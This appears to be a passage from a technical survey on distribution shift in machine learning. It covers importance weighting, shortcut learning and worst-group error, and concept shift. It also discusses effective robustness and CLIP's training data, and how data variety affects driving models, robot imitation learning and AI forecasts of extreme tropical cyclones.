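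The drop from 0.666 to 0.525 is weak evidence by itself, because the test set had only three diseased images from the second scanner. Networks trained only on male patients, with images from both scanners, scored 0.693 on the same images. Sourget and colleagues also tracked the predicted probabilities during training, and these differed clearly between the two scanners among the thousands of healthy patients as well. That difference and the high overall score make a shortcut likely.

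### What importance weighting costs

Weighting each example by w(x) = P_deploy(x)/P_train(x), the cheap alternative to collecting new data, is called importance weighting. Shimodaira analysed it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The weighted training loss matches the deployment loss on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell] = \int \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)\,P_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell]$$

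Weighting each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training removes a bias that arises when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. Without the weights, such a model fits the common training inputs at the expense of rare ones. Shimodaira shows that equal weights are best in the limit of large samples if the model can represent the true relation. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies between equal weights and full weighting by this ratio.

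The lower bias comes at the price of higher variance, because the result now depends heavily on a few examples. The effective sample size measures how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 990 of 1,000 training examples come from group A and 10 from group B, while deployment has equal numbers of each. Each example's weight is its group's share of the deployment data divided by its share of the training data, which is 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 for group A and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for group B. Across all the training examples, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 25,250, so the effective sample size is about 1,000²/25,250 ≈ 40.

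Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the groups differ. The simplest model predicts one number for everybody, and its target here is the average label in deployment. The last two columns show its squared error, with a noise variance of 1, when the groups' averages differ by 1 or by 0.3.

| Weights | Group B's share | n_eff | Variance | Error, difference 1 | Error, difference 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
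| Equal | 1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.241 | 0.023 |
| Square root of w | 9% | 600 | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.017 |
| Full w | 50% | 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Full weighting cuts the error to a tenth when the groups differ greatly. When they differ little, it does slightly worse than no weighting, and using the square root of the weights does better than both. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) describes raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 in this way. *FOSSIL* (2025), a weighting method for small and unbalanced datasets, limits the spread of the weights so that the effective sample size stays proportional to n.

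Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that the ratio of effective to actual sample size, n_eff/n, approaches a fixed value as the dataset grows. Here that value is about 4%, so each 1,000 further examples from the same source add about 40 to the effective sample size. They also prove that extra input features can never raise this value. If each of 50 independent features alone reduced it to 90%, all 50 together would reduce it to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and 1,000 examples would count as about five. They therefore recommend selecting features before weighting, which is safe only if the discarded features do not affect the label.

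### Why the weights lose their effect in large networks

Importance weighting changes a model by changing which training errors it makes. A network that classifies every training example correctly has no such errors to redistribute, and it leaves no residuals for a robust loss to cap.

Suppose a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. It can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up all its parameters, which makes every prediction more confident. Once the scale c is large, the loss on example i is about e^(−c·mᵢ), where mᵢ is the example's distance from the decision boundary. An importance weight changes this to

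$$w_i\,e^{-c\,m_i} = e^{-c\left(m_i - \frac{\log w_i}{c}\right)}$$

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 3.9/c. As training continues, c grows and this distance shrinks toward zero. The classifier approaches the max-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples and depends only on where the examples are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. The same happened when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, and when they trained a language model to recognise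 paraphrases.

A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect because it stops c from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training and doesn't limit c, did not restore the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect fades.

In practice, the weights often still matter, because few people train for that long. The language model needed more than 100 epochs for its predictions to settle under the most extreme weights, whereas three or four epochs are typical. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, and neither is related to the deployment mix.

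### Larger models and the rarest group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured the consequences for small groups. In one of their datasets, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people are men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Another dataset, Waterbirds, combines birds and backgrounds much as in the example above. They weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, and recorded the highest error of any group.

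| Dataset | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models had zero training error, so they classified every blond man in the training set correctly, but they did not learn to recognise new ones. Their average error was still lower than the small models'. Without the weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

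Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of images a model must memorise. In the bird example with 1,000 images, a model that relies on the background must memorise the 50 images with misleading backgrounds, while a model that relies on shape must memorise about 100. Memorising an image takes larger parameters, and training favours the smallest parameters that fit the data exactly, so a large model uses the background. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. When the weights make images with mismatched backgrounds count for half of the loss, the background is right for only half of the weighted data, so a small model does better by using shape.

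"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" analyzes a linear classifier with one shortcut feature, one reliable but noisy feature and many pure noise features. It proves that the squared norm of the parameters grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses the reliable feature. In simulations, larger models did worse on the rarest groups only when the majority was large and the shortcut was less noisy than the reliable feature.

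If this explanation is right, discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size should help. If the bird dataset keeps only 50 of the images with matching backgrounds, the background misleads in half of the remaining 100 images and shape in about ten, so a model that relies on shape now has fewer exceptions to memorise than one that relies on background. On CelebA, balancing the groups this way left 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with weighted examples. Their average errors were about the same.

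Discarding data increases variance more than weighting does. In the 990-to-10 example, it leaves 20 examples, half the effective sample size of full weighting. Discarding still works better in large networks because it changes which solution they learn, while weights eventually stop having that effect. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed a network's predictions and that weighting did not undo the change. Both methods require someone to identify the groups in the training data.

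These results seem to contradict the random-feature theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which additional hidden units reduce the error under covariate shift. The assumptions differ in three ways:

- In that theory, one linear rule connects inputs to labels everywhere, and every direction matters about equally. No feature predicts the label only because of how people collected the data.
- The theory measures the average error in deployment, which also fell with size in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. They were concerned with the worst group.
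- Sagawa and colleagues trained with weights, which help small models and have little effect on models that fit everything. Part of the small models' advantage is that they respond to the correction.

When Sagawa and colleagues removed the shortcut from their simulated data or balanced the groups, the large models had the lowest worst-group error. Extra width mainly reduces variance, not the bias that a shortcut causes.

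### Learning what to ignore from pairs

Another approach tells the model which differences between images should not matter. Bai, Currie and colleagues, in *GRIT*, use pairs of inputs with the same relevant content, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. Their method works on the features of a network that someone has already trained:

1. Subtract the features of one member of each pair from those of the other.
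2. Find the r directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from every training example, and fit a classifier to the rest.

In the bird example, changing only the background changes only the background feature. The method removes that feature, so the classifier has to use shape. Its accuracy is then 90% on any mix of backgrounds, compared with 95% before on images like the training ones.

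In real pairs, the two photographs of a bird may also differ in blur, which sometimes changes the shape reading. If the errors are independent, the average squared difference within a pair is 4 for the background and 0.72 for shape. Removing only the direction in which the pairs differ most, the background, still does not affect shape. A common alternative penalises the model for predicting differently on the two photographs, which penalises both features. At a penalty strength of 1, the weight on shape falls from 0.8 to 0.41, while a weight of 0.12 remains on the background.

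Bai and colleagues prove that the error from estimating the directions shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of pairs, and grows with the noise relative to the weakest direction that the pairs reveal. Pairs that vary different things are therefore more useful than many pairs that all vary the same thing. On UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, using pairs for both shortcuts gave higher worst-group accuracy than using pairs for only one.

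On two other image datasets, adding the method to eight ways of training a classifier raised the average accuracy on shifted data every time. It beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. All of this concerns linear classifiers on fixed features and assumes that the remaining features have the same relation to the label everywhere. The method also needs a source of pairs, which for the chest X-rays might be patients imaged by both scanners within a short time.

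### When the labels are out of date

Importance weighting cannot correct old labels under concept shift. Patients with a reading of 135/85 were all labeled "not hypertensive" before the 2017 blood pressure guideline, and reweighting them does not change those labels.

Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derived the exact error of ridge regression when the true weights change between training and deployment. The change affects the bias but not the variance. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1 in training and κ in deployment. A model with no data predicts zero and has an error of κ². A model with unlimited data learns the training weight exactly and has an error of (1 − κ)². More training data therefore helps only if κ is above one half. If κ is 0.8, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.04, and if κ is 0.4,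 it rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

With many features of equal variance, the condition becomes κ cos θ > ½, where κ is the length of the new weight vector relative to the old one and θ is the angle between them. The condition doesn't depend on the amount of label noise. If some features keep their old effect and the others, such as shortcuts, lose theirs, the features that keep their effect must carry more than half of the signal.

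The effect of more data can also reverse when features have unequal variances. A model learns high-variance features from few examples and low-variance ones only from many. If the effects of the low-variance features have changed by deployment, the error first falls and then rises as the model learns the outdated effects. If the effects of the high-variance features have changed, the error can rise first and then fall. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty throughout, so these reversals are not double descent.

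Image classifiers behaved similarly. Classifiers trained on 10,000 to 60,000 handwritten digits were tested on images whose low-variance components had been shuffled between images, so that these components no longer carried information about the digit. When few components remained intact, the classifiers trained on more images were less accurate than those trained on fewer.

A few new labels can give a more accurate estimate than any number of old ones. If the old labels are biased by 0.3 and the noise variance is 1, the average of unlimited old labels has a squared error of 0.09, while the average of 12 new labels has an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083.

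Detecting the problem also requires new labels. Chen and Xia bound the deployment error by the training error plus a term for each kind of shift. The covariate-shift term is multiplied by how steeply the model's output can change with its input, so a smoother model reduces it. For a given loss function, no choice of model reduces the concept-shift term. Chen and Xia estimate the concept-shift term by matching training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and comparing the labels.

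Chen and Xia studied a public competition to predict how well enzymes withstand heat, in which thousands of entrants had struggled with new enzyme families. They trained a network on 60 families and tested it on each of 120 others. They attribute the failure mainly to concept shift between families.

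## More data or more varied data: experiments that change the training set

Weighting, balancing and pairing mostly rework existing examples. Researchers who collect new data can gather more examples of the same kind or examples from more kinds of situation. To compare the two approaches, they need a baseline, because a model that improves on ordinary test data usually improves on shifted data too.

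### The straight line between two accuracies

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the image sources and the labelling instructions. They then tested a decade's worth of classifiers. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one. In percentage points,

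$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

By the first formula, a CIFAR-10 model with 90% accuracy on the old test set gets about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% gets about 88%.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new test sets. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the ImageNet models recovered their original accuracy almost exactly. Researchers had also tuned models on the old test sets for years, but if that had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, and they gained more.

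*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and to larger shifts, such as satellite images from later years. The line fits best after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On nine of ten pairs of datasets, a straight line then explained at least 94% of the variation between models. Nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Tripuraneni and colleagues' exact line for random-feature models covers only changes in width, so it can't fully explain these results.

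Miller and colleagues also trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images. With more images, models moved up the same line relating accuracy on the ordinary test set to accuracy on the shifted ones. So more data of the same kind helps under these shifts, by as much as the gain on the ordinary test set predicts.

This is why researchers measure effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the line predicts. If β is the line fitted to a set of baseline models, a new model f has

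$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

An ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on the original test set should get about 63% on Recht and colleagues' new test set. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

### When the line breaks

The linear relationship between a model's accuracy on its original distribution and its accuracy on a shifted one is an empirical pattern, and it fails for some shifts. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test hospital does not appear in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

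Random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 also weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and noisy images. A straight line explained only 44% of the variation, but 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance matrix as the images. Ordinary pixel noise is a hard shift, whereas the matched noise raises every ratio r_i/λ_i by the same factor.

Shortcuts can make accuracy under distribution shift fall as accuracy on the original data rises. In the waterbird example, a model that relies on the background is more accurate on the original images than one that relies on shape, but much less accurate once the backgrounds are random.

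Reversals of this kind occur in real data too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites three benchmarks in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a task whose training data are known to contain shortcuts. Question-answering benchmarks with milder shifts show the usual positive correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels together with irrelevant input features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. This is probably because a model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which does little harm until those features vary more.

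In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks show a clean upward line, even if shortcuts are common, because they don't test for shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line.

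A second explanation is that averaging over a whole test set can hide failures on parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, but the images in these had recognisable content in common, which chance would not produce.

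The line can also be the wrong summary when one group matters most. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data from several sources, where the link between source and label changes between training and deployment, as with the two X-ray scanners. Accuracy on the worst group after the change varied nearly linearly with the size of the change, but could not be predicted from accuracy on the worst group in the original mix. A developer can therefore measure accuracy on a few artificial mixes and extrapolate to others.

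Like changing the training data, changing the type of classifier can make a model more accurate on shifted data than its original accuracy would predict. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, whereas the usual discriminative classifier learns only what separates the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that on some benchmarks, generative classifiers did better on shifted data than discriminative ones of equal original accuracy. On those benchmarks, the generative classifiers' original accuracy was the same or lower.

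### The images behind CLIP

Despite years of research, no method had beaten the line on ImageNet's natural shifts before CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP trains one network on the images and another on the captions, so that an image and its caption have similar representations. It can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test set, compared with about 12 for typical ImageNet models.

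Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, which images were used, the captions, the phrases used at test time, and the training loss. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because training on random subsets of the same data had not changed effective robustness.

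To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on these captions by CLIP's method and another on the ordinary class labels of the same images. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, far less than that of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

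They then ran the opposite test, keeping the varied images and removing almost all the language. YFCC-15M is a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The result was close to CLIP trained on the same collection:

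| Trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The last two candidate explanations also failed. None of more than a hundred variations in the test phrases raised effective robustness by more than mixing the model's answers with random guesses did, and that mixing inflates the measure by lowering accuracy. Other training methods with a similar loss gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

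This is strong evidence that the choice of images matters, though Fang and colleagues' models were much less accurate than OpenAI's. The evidence that variety is what matters is weaker, because they compared whole collections and never changed variety on its own. Much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the two collections differ more in how people selected the photographs than in where the photographs came from.

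It is also unclear how far the result shows generalisation to new kinds of image. One of the shifted test sets consists of black-and-white sketches, which are new to a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but a collection of 400 million web images almost certainly contains many. CLIP may do well on them because its training data cover them. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar question about methods that train on several kinds of image and test on an unseen kind. Their scores rose sharply once they started from networks pretrained on web images, so the pretraining data may explain part of their success.

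Varied pretraining data do not always make a model more robust to distribution shift. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for other tasks. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, these networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but both groups followed the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a wildlife camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

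More recent work on satellite images fits that conjecture. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports results on EarthShift, a benchmark with unseen places, sensors and periods. Networks pretrained on satellite images had no advantage over networks pretrained on ImageNet or trained only on the labelled task. All lost roughly 15 to 20 percent.

A shortcut in the later training data can also cancel the benefit of pretraining. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compared DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with a linear model on a popular collection of genuine and fake news articles. DistilBERT did better on a random test split but much worse on unfamiliar topics, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on genuine and on fake articles) was 61%, against 95% for the linear model. On articles from a different period, DistilBERT kept a slight lead.

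### Driving under changed conditions

A simulator lets researchers change one condition at a time. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, used one that turns recorded drives into realistic scenes in which a trained model can steer. They described each scene by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained models in one environment and tested them with one, two or three factors changed. Each test used 100 episodes, each lasting up to 200 steps, or about seven seconds of driving.

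The base environment was a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. The best model trained only on these drives was a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its success rate fell from 100% to 63% with one factor changed, 56% with two and 49% with three, so most of the drop came with the first change. Across the models, moving from rural to urban roads or from day to night each lowered the success rate by about 31 percentage points. Swapping cars for animals lowered it by about 10, and rain by about 7.

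The effects are not additive. Performance fell by about 29 points when both the scene and the time of day changed, slightly less than when either changed alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting in a city makes edges visible again at night. Several combinations of a new season and a switch from day to night lowered performance by 70 to 80 points.

The largest gains came from pretraining on other images. The simple transformer averaged 57% over all the changed conditions. A similar model that used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision-language network, averaged 88.5% and did not get worse as more factors changed. But it took more than two seconds per decision, which is too slow for real driving, while the simple transformer took 17 milliseconds. Features from two smaller pretrained networks gave 84% and 86% with a few times the computation of the simple model.

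Mallak and Maalouf then trained the BLIP-2 model on one, two or three environments. The second was the same rural road at night, and the third was an urban road by day. The table gives the success rates for some of the conditions.

| Test condition | 1 environment | 2 environments | 3 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer day (home) | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Urban, summer day | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training |
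| Urban, summer day, rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, summer day, rain, animals | 84.8% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Rural, summer night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, autumn day, animals | 99.2% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Rural, winter day, snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

The urban result improved by 9.5 points although the added data contained no urban roads. The other conditions do not support a general benefit from variety. Across the twelve conditions that were new to both the one-environment and the two-environment model, the second environment raised success in five and lowered it in seven, and the average stayed at about 90%. It even lowered success at night when the road users were animals.

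Adding urban roads gave a clearer gain. In the four unseen urban conditions that allow a comparison, average success rose from 79% with one training environment to 90% with three. In the eight rural ones, it fell from 97% to 96%. The added variety therefore helped mainly in the type of environment that the new data covered.

These figures are noisy: if the 100 episodes in each test were independent, the 9.5-point gain would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the models drove the same routes. Mallak and Maalouf also do not state how many drives each mixed training set contained, so part of the improvement with three environments could come from having more data.

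Mallak and Maalouf's comparison of 5 and 14 recorded drives overstates the effect of data quantity, because the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. They report that average success rose by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. Five summer drives gave 52.4%, so nearly tripling the data within summer added 4.8 points, and the change of season accounted for the other 7. One autumn drive gave 51.5%, better than five spring drives.

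Training on five drives in winter snow gave 50.9% on average, but 98% when only one factor changed, compared with 65% for five summer drives. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that training in harsh conditions protects against single changes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because changing one factor leads to different test conditions for the snowy drives than for the summer drives, and those for the snowy drives may be easier.

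### Robots, rooms and repetitions

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates quantity from variety much more cleanly. The researchers taught a robot arm by imitation. People performed a task with a hand-held gripper that recorded images and movements, and a network learned to predict the movements from the images. The two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied three quantities separately:

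- the number of objects, with everything in one room
- the number of environments, with one object throughout
- the number of demonstrations for each object or environment

In another experiment, each of 32 training environments had its own object, and the robot then had to handle new objects in new environments. Testers scored each step of a task from 0 to 3 without knowing which model they were watching, and the researchers rescaled the total so that 1 is perfect. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on the real robot.

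Variety mattered most. With a single environment and object, the pouring robot scored 0.05 in new settings. With 32 pairs of environment and object, it scored 0.88. For N pairs, a power law fitted to the reported scores gives

$$\text{pouring: } 1-\text{score} \approx 1.07\,N^{-0.58} \qquad\quad \text{mouse: } 1-\text{score} \approx 1.26\,N^{-0.68}$$

Each doubling of the number of pairs therefore removes a third or more of the remaining gap. The researchers extrapolate that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach 0.99, 37 times as many as they tested. They assume that the gap can shrink to zero, and acknowledge that six data points were too few to estimate a floor for it.

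Extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair (400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). In a separate run with 64 objects spread over 16 environments, the pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler's formula for randomly reweighted populations predicts this kind of plateau. Once each environment has 50 demonstrations, nearly all the remaining error depends on the number of environments.

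Using several objects in each environment raised the score when there were few environments, but made almost no difference when there were 16. The researchers therefore recommend one object per environment, in as many environments as possible, with about 50 demonstrations each. They tested this on two new tasks, using data that four people collected in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar environments, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of trials at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers.

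The recipe depends on variety the network had already learned from other data, since its image-processing part came from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large image collection. Training the same design from scratch on the same demonstrations lowered the pouring score from 0.90 to 0.03. Freezing the pretrained part while training on the demonstrations gave a score of zero, whereas the driving models did well with frozen features. The tasks did not require great dexterity, and harder ones may need more than 50 demonstrations per setting.

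### What variety costs

Reaching a new setting takes time that could have gone into more examples from the current one. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they choose between visiting more towns and interviewing more people in each. Suppose that the average outcome differs between settings with variance u², that outcomes within a setting have variance s², and that a team collects m examples in each of K settings. The average over all the examples then has variance

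$$\frac{u^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{Km}$$

If opening a new setting costs as much as collecting c examples, the total cost is K(c + m). Minimising the variance for a fixed cost gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,s^2}{u^2}}$$

Suppose s² is four times u², a new setting costs as much as 16 examples, and the budget equals the cost of 240 examples. The variance is then lowest, at 0.15u², with eight examples in each of ten settings. Four settings with 44 examples each give 0.27u², even though they yield more than twice as many examples. Fourteen settings with one example each give 0.36u². The best m does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should be spent on more settings, each with the same number of examples.

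If collecting examples from new settings takes no extra effort, the formula implies that one example from each is best. The robot results contradict this when data are scarce. The next table rearranges the scores so that the total number of demonstrations stays about the same down each column.

| Pairs of environment and object | Pouring, about 230 demonstrations | Mouse, about 230 | Pouring, about 900 | Mouse, about 900 |
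|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | | |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.38 | | |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With about 900 demonstrations, more pairs were always better. With about 230, the score peaked at 8 pairs for pouring and 16 for the mouse, and was lower at 32, where each pair had only about seven demonstrations. Each score averages 40 trials and could easily be off by several hundredths, as the lower pouring score for the larger dataset at 8 pairs suggests. But the decline appears in both tasks. The survey formula describes an average, not a learned skill, and a network may need several demonstrations in one setting to learn which features of the scene matter for the movement.

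More varied training data can also lower accuracy on familiar inputs. The driving model lost 1.7 points in its original environment when it also trained on a second one, which Mallak and Maalouf attribute to limited capacity. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar drop in two models that answer questions about images, with 7 and 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer, then tested them on kinds of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data. As the fine-tuning covered more kinds, accuracy on the unseen kinds rose, but accuracy fell on ordinary images, where the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that stops using the background in the waterbird example loses accuracy in the same way.

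New sources can do harm if they differ in their labels as well as their inputs, as the second X-ray scanner did. The robot study avoided this because people performed the same task in every room. A medical dataset could do the same by including both sick and healthy patients from every hospital, in similar proportions, but this makes each new hospital more expensive to add.

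## Inputs unlike anything in the training data

More varied training data help only with conditions that someone has recorded. The strongest storms and hottest days are rare, but they are also when forecasts matter most. Weather forecasting is therefore a good test of how a model handles inputs with no close match in its training data.

An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six or twelve hours later. Repeating that step gives a forecast for many days ahead.

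### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, can learn about strong cyclones from weak ones. They trained it on several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. For one version of the training data, Sun and colleagues removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. Another version lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and another lacked them only in the North Atlantic.

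They trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they treat as Category 5, meaning their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Intensify fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | About the same |
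| No strong storms in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Storms there all intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Storms there all intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The failure came from removing the strong storms from the training data, since removing a quarter of the data did no harm by itself.

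The error was large for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose pressure fell to about 960 hPa in ERA5. The researchers ran the five networks in each version of the model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per version. Nearly all the forecasts from the versions trained on the full data or the control data went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In the version trained without strong storms, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and Sun and colleagues report that none went below 980 hPa. All five networks in that version made the same mistake, so the error behaves like bias, and averaging their forecasts would not remove it.

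The networks did worst when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. They weakened it towards the range of intensities in that data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Many researchers hope that building physical laws into such models will help them extrapolate. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference around the centre balances the forces that come from the wind's rotation. Near the centre, forecasts from the full-data networks violated this balance about as much as those from the networks trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of the failure and that enforcing the balance might not fix it.

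### Why average scores hid the failure

The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on the usual measures of forecast quality, with similar errors over the whole globe and over the tropics and similar forecasts of Category 1 and 2 storms. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are common in the training data.

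A global average gives cyclones little weight because they cover so little area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) cites an estimate that they occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose a model's squared error is 1 everywhere, and removing the strong storms from its training data raises it to 5 inside cyclones. The global average then rises from 1 to 1.02, and the root-mean-square error rises by only 1%. A model can therefore fail on the most dangerous storms while its average score barely changes.

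### Learning from storms elsewhere

Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better than those trained without strong storms from any ocean. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the network trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on all the data. This surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

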